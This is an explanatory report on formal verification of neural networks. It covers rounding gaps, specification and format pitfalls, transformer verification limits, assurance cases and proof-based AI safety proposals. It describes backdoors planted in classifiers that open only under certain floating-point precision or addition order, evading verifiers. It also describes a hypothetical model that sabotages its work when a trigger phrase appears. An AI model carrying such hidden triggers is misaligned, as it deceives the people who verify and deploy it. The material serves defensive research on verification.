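The certificates described so far apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but almost every deployed network rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds cover every output the deployed program can produce. They built networks that show how much practical soundness can differ from soundness for the real-number network.

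In 32-bit arithmetic, whole numbers just above $2^{24}$ are two apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. A neuron that computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

from left to right outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues added such a detector to a classifier of handwritten digits and connected it to a backdoor that changes the answers. With the backdoor set to open at 0, the classifier got 98.11% of the test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

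Three more detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest one to catch adds 512 ones, adds a huge number, and then subtracts that number. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the software adds the huge number first, rounding discards the ones and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues ran each order-detecting network in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and the number of images processed at once. They also gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN.

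| Detector | Exact value | Backdoor opens at | Environments where it opened | Configurations misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 32-bit arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 15 | Any value except 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

(For the one configuration that itself used 32-bit arithmetic, they reversed the precision backdoor so that it opened in 64-bit arithmetic.)

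The Order 1 network's score depended on how many images it received at once. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

Checking certificates in exact arithmetic would not solve this. In three of the four rows, the exact value keeps the backdoor closed, so the ideal network is a good classifier and its robustness claims can be true. An exact checker would correctly accept valid certificates for these networks. It would help only with Order 1, which every verifier already caught. It would, however, defeat the attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits rounding inside the verifier.

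Rounding seems to matter much less when nobody designs the network to exploit it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated small networks from VNN-COMP into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 properties that had them. This result is about counterexamples, not proofs, but it suggests that rounding is mainly a danger when a claim holds by a tiny margin or the network comes from a supplier the buyer has no reason to trust.

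### Leaving room for rounding

If the deployed program always adds in one known order, a verifier can add in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way, with the same precision and rounding, contain the deployed output. This could suit an aircraft computer that runs the same compiled code for years, but not software that switches methods depending on the workload. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

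A cruder method avoids the search. By a standard result in numerical analysis, adding $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in any order gives an error of at most

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i| ,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the detector with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026. The computed value could therefore lie anywhere between −514 and 1,538 as far as the checker knows, and the checker would have to allow for an open backdoor. For an ordinary neuron that adds 3,072 terms whose sizes total 10, the bound is only about 0.002. Many certificates could probably absorb errors of that size, though the allowances grow from layer to layer and would sink claims with thin margins.

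The bound also assumes that the software computes a plain sum. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the software may use another algorithm for convolutions, such as one based on the Fourier transform, which performs different operations and would need its own error bound.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order, because integers have the same sum however they are arranged. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit integers anyway to save memory and power. However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that mainstream verifiers represent networks with real numbers, so integer networks need different methods. For some networks whose weights and activations take only two values, robustness can be expressed as a SAT problem. The verified SAT checkers could then check the unsat answers, provided the translation into clauses is correct.

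### Verifying the code directly

A more ambitious approach is to verify the program that runs instead of the ideal network. SoftSign, a simple activation function, shows why this could matter. It computes $x / (|x| + 1)$, which over the real numbers never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the output falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at roughly $x = 15.000003$, so a proof that SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers does not hold for the program.

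Manino and colleagues tested whether existing software verifiers can handle such code. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
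|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't hide a danger. PeSCo's ten false proofs, all for networks built from logical formulas, are more serious.

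Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 properties of small control networks from VNN-COMP, and the other tools solved none. Giving the tools explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh helped little overall.

The benchmark has led to fewer wrong verdicts from some tools. ESBMC's 2023 version gives 295 wrong verdicts on it, and the 2024 version, which its developers corrected after seeing an earlier edition, gives none. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version got 231 programs right and ten wrong, and the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong. For now, a manufacturer would probably do better to certify the ideal network with some margin and bound the rounding separately.

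### Is it the same network?

Verifiers read networks in a standard file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and there is no standard way to convert the file back. If the product runs the original version, the certificate covers the converted copy rather than the deployed network. Even if the product loads the ONNX file, the software that runs it may still change the network by merging layers to save time. A hash can prove that two files are identical, but it can't verify what the software does with the file after loading it.

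Preprocessing can make a claim cover smaller image changes than its radius suggests. Suppose the product divides every brightness value by 0.25 before passing the image to the network, which makes each change four times as large. If the claim's radius of 2/255 applies to the network's input, the claim covers changes of only 0.5/255 in the original image. Brightness changes in steps of 1/255, so the certificate would be valid but practically worthless, because it would cover no image except the original.

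This mistake is easy to prevent. Division by a constant is linear, so the manufacturer can add it to the network as an extra first layer and state the radius in terms of the original image. The manufacturer can add cropping to a fixed area and simple resizing the same way, but not the camera, which can also affect accuracy. One study that Cordeiro and colleagues cite found accuracy differences of 6% between platforms once it included camera noise and image processing.

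### Does the claim say what its author meant?

VNN-COMP's specification language, VNN-LIB, describes the counterexamples to look for, so whoever writes a specification has to negate the robustness claim by hand. For a ten-class network, the file must list nine possible misclassifications, one for each wrong class. If one is missing, an unsat answer proves only that no allowed perturbation makes the network choose any of the other eight, and a certificate for this weaker claim would still pass every check.

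Such slips are easy to miss in a long file. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The original version of VNN-LIB had no formal definition, and Ladner and colleagues report that each tool had its own parser, and that the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. A verifier and a checker could therefore read the same file differently. VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes much of this with a formal grammar and strict types, and it can express properties that involve several networks. The network files are still a weak point because their format, ONNX, has no formal semantics. Its documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. A working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

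A well-written claim can still concern the wrong hazard. Moving the camera slightly, like rotating the image, can change some pixels by far more than 2/255. A region of radius 2/255 also contains countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce. Those patterns matter if an attacker can alter the image file, but much less if the danger is fog.

Some benchmarks state claims in more meaningful terms. LinearizeNN, in VNN-COMP, concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller and treated the two as one network. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers a range of positions, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But it covers only images that the generator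 can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway at night if the generator can't produce one.

### One input at a time

A robustness claim covers one input and the inputs very close to it. The network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 has 6,604 such claims, but a product using it would hardly ever receive an image that any of them covers. Two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart usually differ by far more than two brightness steps in at least one pixel.

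If new images come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the verifier should be able to prove robustness for about 66% of them as well, give or take one percentage point. This is an ordinary statistical estimate, so it fails if the new images come from somewhere else. Users also can't tell from the estimate which images are in the 66%.

To find out whether the network is robust on a new image, the product would have to run the verifier on that image, which can take many minutes. The result would also mean less than it does for a test image, because researchers know the correct class of each test image and count only those that the network classifies correctly. In use, the correct class is unknown. If the network classifies a lorry as a bird, a certificate may prove that it makes the same mistake for every nearby image.

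A certificate can cover more when the network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has five inputs, and its engineers wrote properties that cover whole classes of situations. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A certificate for this property covers every such encounter within the stated ranges of distance and speed, including ones that have never occurred. Nobody can write a similar property for photographs, because no formula describes all the pictures that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore write properties for small regions around examples they already have.

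### How far proofs reach into language models

The transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 are tiny compared with deployed ones. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 13 million times as many. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but that network has no attention layers, and some of its 18 claims allow changes to only one pixel.

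The multiplications in attention layers, which existing certificates cannot express directly, make verification itself hard, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Attention also turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and a verifier that forgets this loses a lot. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights:

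$$0.5 \le s_1 \le 0.7, \qquad 0.3 \le s_2 \le 0.5, \qquad 0.2 \le s_3 \le 0.4 .$$

These limits alone would allow $s_2$ to equal $s_1$, but the total must also be 1. Since $s_1$ and $s_3$ take up at least 0.7 of it, $s_2$ is at most 0.3 and $s_1$ is always larger. This argument is a weighted sum of linear constraints, so a Farkas vector could certify it, but the multiplications are harder to certify.

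Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard bound propagation has to keep its matrices on a single graphics processor, and they adapt methods from model training to spread the matrices over several. Bounds are also improving. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verify many instances that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage grows with network depth.

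The largest language models with results of this kind are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Zhang and colleagues report end-to-end results for the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. They perturb the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, by 3% to 7% of the smallest change that swapping in another word would cause. The region therefore contains no other text that a user could type. The results also depend on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers double for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the doubled estimate is not a proven bound, so a checker of the kind described here would have to reject it. For a version with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

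In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use regions that do contain other words, namely synonyms of each word in a sentence. But verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff prove bounds for one layer at a time. They build each layer's input region from samples of the earlier layers' outputs. An input they didn't sample might produce values outside that region, so the proofs for separate layers don't combine into a proof about the full model.

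The proofs could be combined if the proven output region of each block of layers fit inside the input region assumed for the next block. In tests, the input region for the sixth layer of GPT-2 was about five times too small. Better bounds or retraining might close this gap, and a certificate could then consist of one piece per block, with a simple check that the pieces fit together.

Many of the claims are false, and even a larger computer can't produce a certificate for a false claim. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. It is also unclear whether the prediction should stay the same, since a good writer might continue a sentence differently after a change of wording.

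### Consistent and harmful

A robustness certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same across a set of similar inputs, but that answer may be harmful. A language model that explains how to make a poison, however the user phrases the question, is perfectly robust on that question. A model could also behave well on every test input and all nearby inputs but sabotage its work whenever a certain phrase appears. Every local robustness claim about the test inputs would still be true, because none of the inputs covered by those claims contains the phrase.

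A verifier would need a formal description of harm to rule out such behaviour. The rule "don't report clear of conflict when another aircraft is ahead" can be written as a few inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "don't help anyone make a weapon" as limits on a model's numerical outputs.

One idea is to look for signs of harm inside the model. Researchers train simpler networks to imitate parts of a language model using features people can label. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the auditor sees features about workplace culture instead and would let the request through. Special training reduced the proven gap between one such network and GPT-2 by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that a feature survives a change of synonyms for only two or three of the 20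 most active features.

### The certificate's place in a safety argument

Engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) works through an example that shows where a certificate fits in such an argument.

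A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and a neural network corrects its sideways speed at regular intervals. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, which extends 3 units to either side of the centre. Let $N$ be the network, $S$ the rest of the software, $W$ the physical world and $\Phi$ the goal. Daggitt and colleagues choose a property $\psi$ of the network and prove two things:

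$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f))) \;\text{ for every controller } f .$$

The second statement doesn't mention the network's weights, so people can prove it with ordinary mathematics. Only the first needs a neural network verifier.

The network receives the current sensor reading $r_1$ and the previous reading $r_0$, and outputs a correction $c$. The property $\psi$ says that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

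$$c = r_0 - 2r_1 + e \quad \text{with } |e| < 1.25 .$$

Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the previous, current and next positions. The car's sideways speed on the last step was $p_1 - p_0 - w_1$, where $w_1$ is the effect of the wind. The controller adds $c$ to this speed, and the wind changes to $w_2$, so

$$p_2 = p_1 + (p_1 - p_0 - w_1) + c + w_2 .$$

Write each reading as the true position plus a sensor error, $r_0 = p_0 + d_0$ and $r_1 = p_1 + d_1$. The positions cancel, which leaves

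$$p_2 = (w_2 - w_1) + d_0 - 2d_1 + e .$$

If the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the size of $p_2$ is less than $1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3$. The car is then still on the road, and its next reading is within 3.25. The same argument applies to every later step, so a car that starts safely never leaves the road.

A certificate supports exactly one claim in this argument, the limit on $e$. The full case needs the others as well:

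| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ideal network keeps $e$ below 1.25 | Checked certificate |
| Rounding doesn't push $e$ past the limit | Error bounds, with some margin in the certificate |
| The car runs the certified network | Hashes, controlled builds, tests |
| If $e$ stays below 1.25, the car stays on the road | The proof above |
| The wind and the sensor stay within their limits | Weather records, sensor tests, monitoring |
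| Other dangers, such as obstacles, are under control | Hazard analysis and separate safeguards |

The certificate is probably the strongest evidence in the table, and the wind is the most likely thing to go wrong. A manufacturer with a limited budget might therefore gain more safety from a better wind sensor than from a better checker. But the proof shows exactly how much the car can tolerate. If tests find sensor errors of up to 0.3, the total rises to 3.15 and the proof fails. The readings can then also reach 3.3, so restoring the proof would require a network with a certified limit of 1.1 on $e$ for all readings between −3.3 and 3.3.

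Earlier work on such systems joined the two proofs by hand, so no program checked that both used the same version of $\psi$. Daggitt and colleagues generate both from a single specification written in a language called Vehicle. They proved the car safe in four theorem provers. In one of them, Rocq, they also proved the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. Vehicle can pass the network property to Marabou. Another of the four provers, Imandra, already has a verified checker for Marabou's certificates, so it would be a natural place to join a checked certificate to the proof about the whole system.

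### Proofs as a route to safe advanced AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a similar structure for much more capable AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Developers would supply a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be only a limit on the probability of harm.

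The car is a small example of this. Its world model fits into a few lines, and its specification is that the car stays within 3 units of the centre. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the dangers people worry about most don't have such models. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body. A valid proof based on a poor model could still be wrong about the world.

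This is a strong objection to proving that an AI system is safe in general. It is weaker against narrower uses, where engineers already have good models and can monitor whether the assumptions hold. To address the problem of scale, Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, proposed a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposed actions before they take effect. The large AI model could then remain unverified. The proofs would cover a particular plan or a small controller, which existing methods have a better chance of handling.

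Writing proofs is also getting easier. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalize their proofs in Lean, which checked them. If AI can do most of that work, the hard part of the proposal will be the world model and the specification. A proof checker cannot compare either with reality, so people would still need experiments, measurements and arguments about what counts as harm. ARIA has also funded work on software implementation, including part of Manino and colleagues' study of floating-point code.
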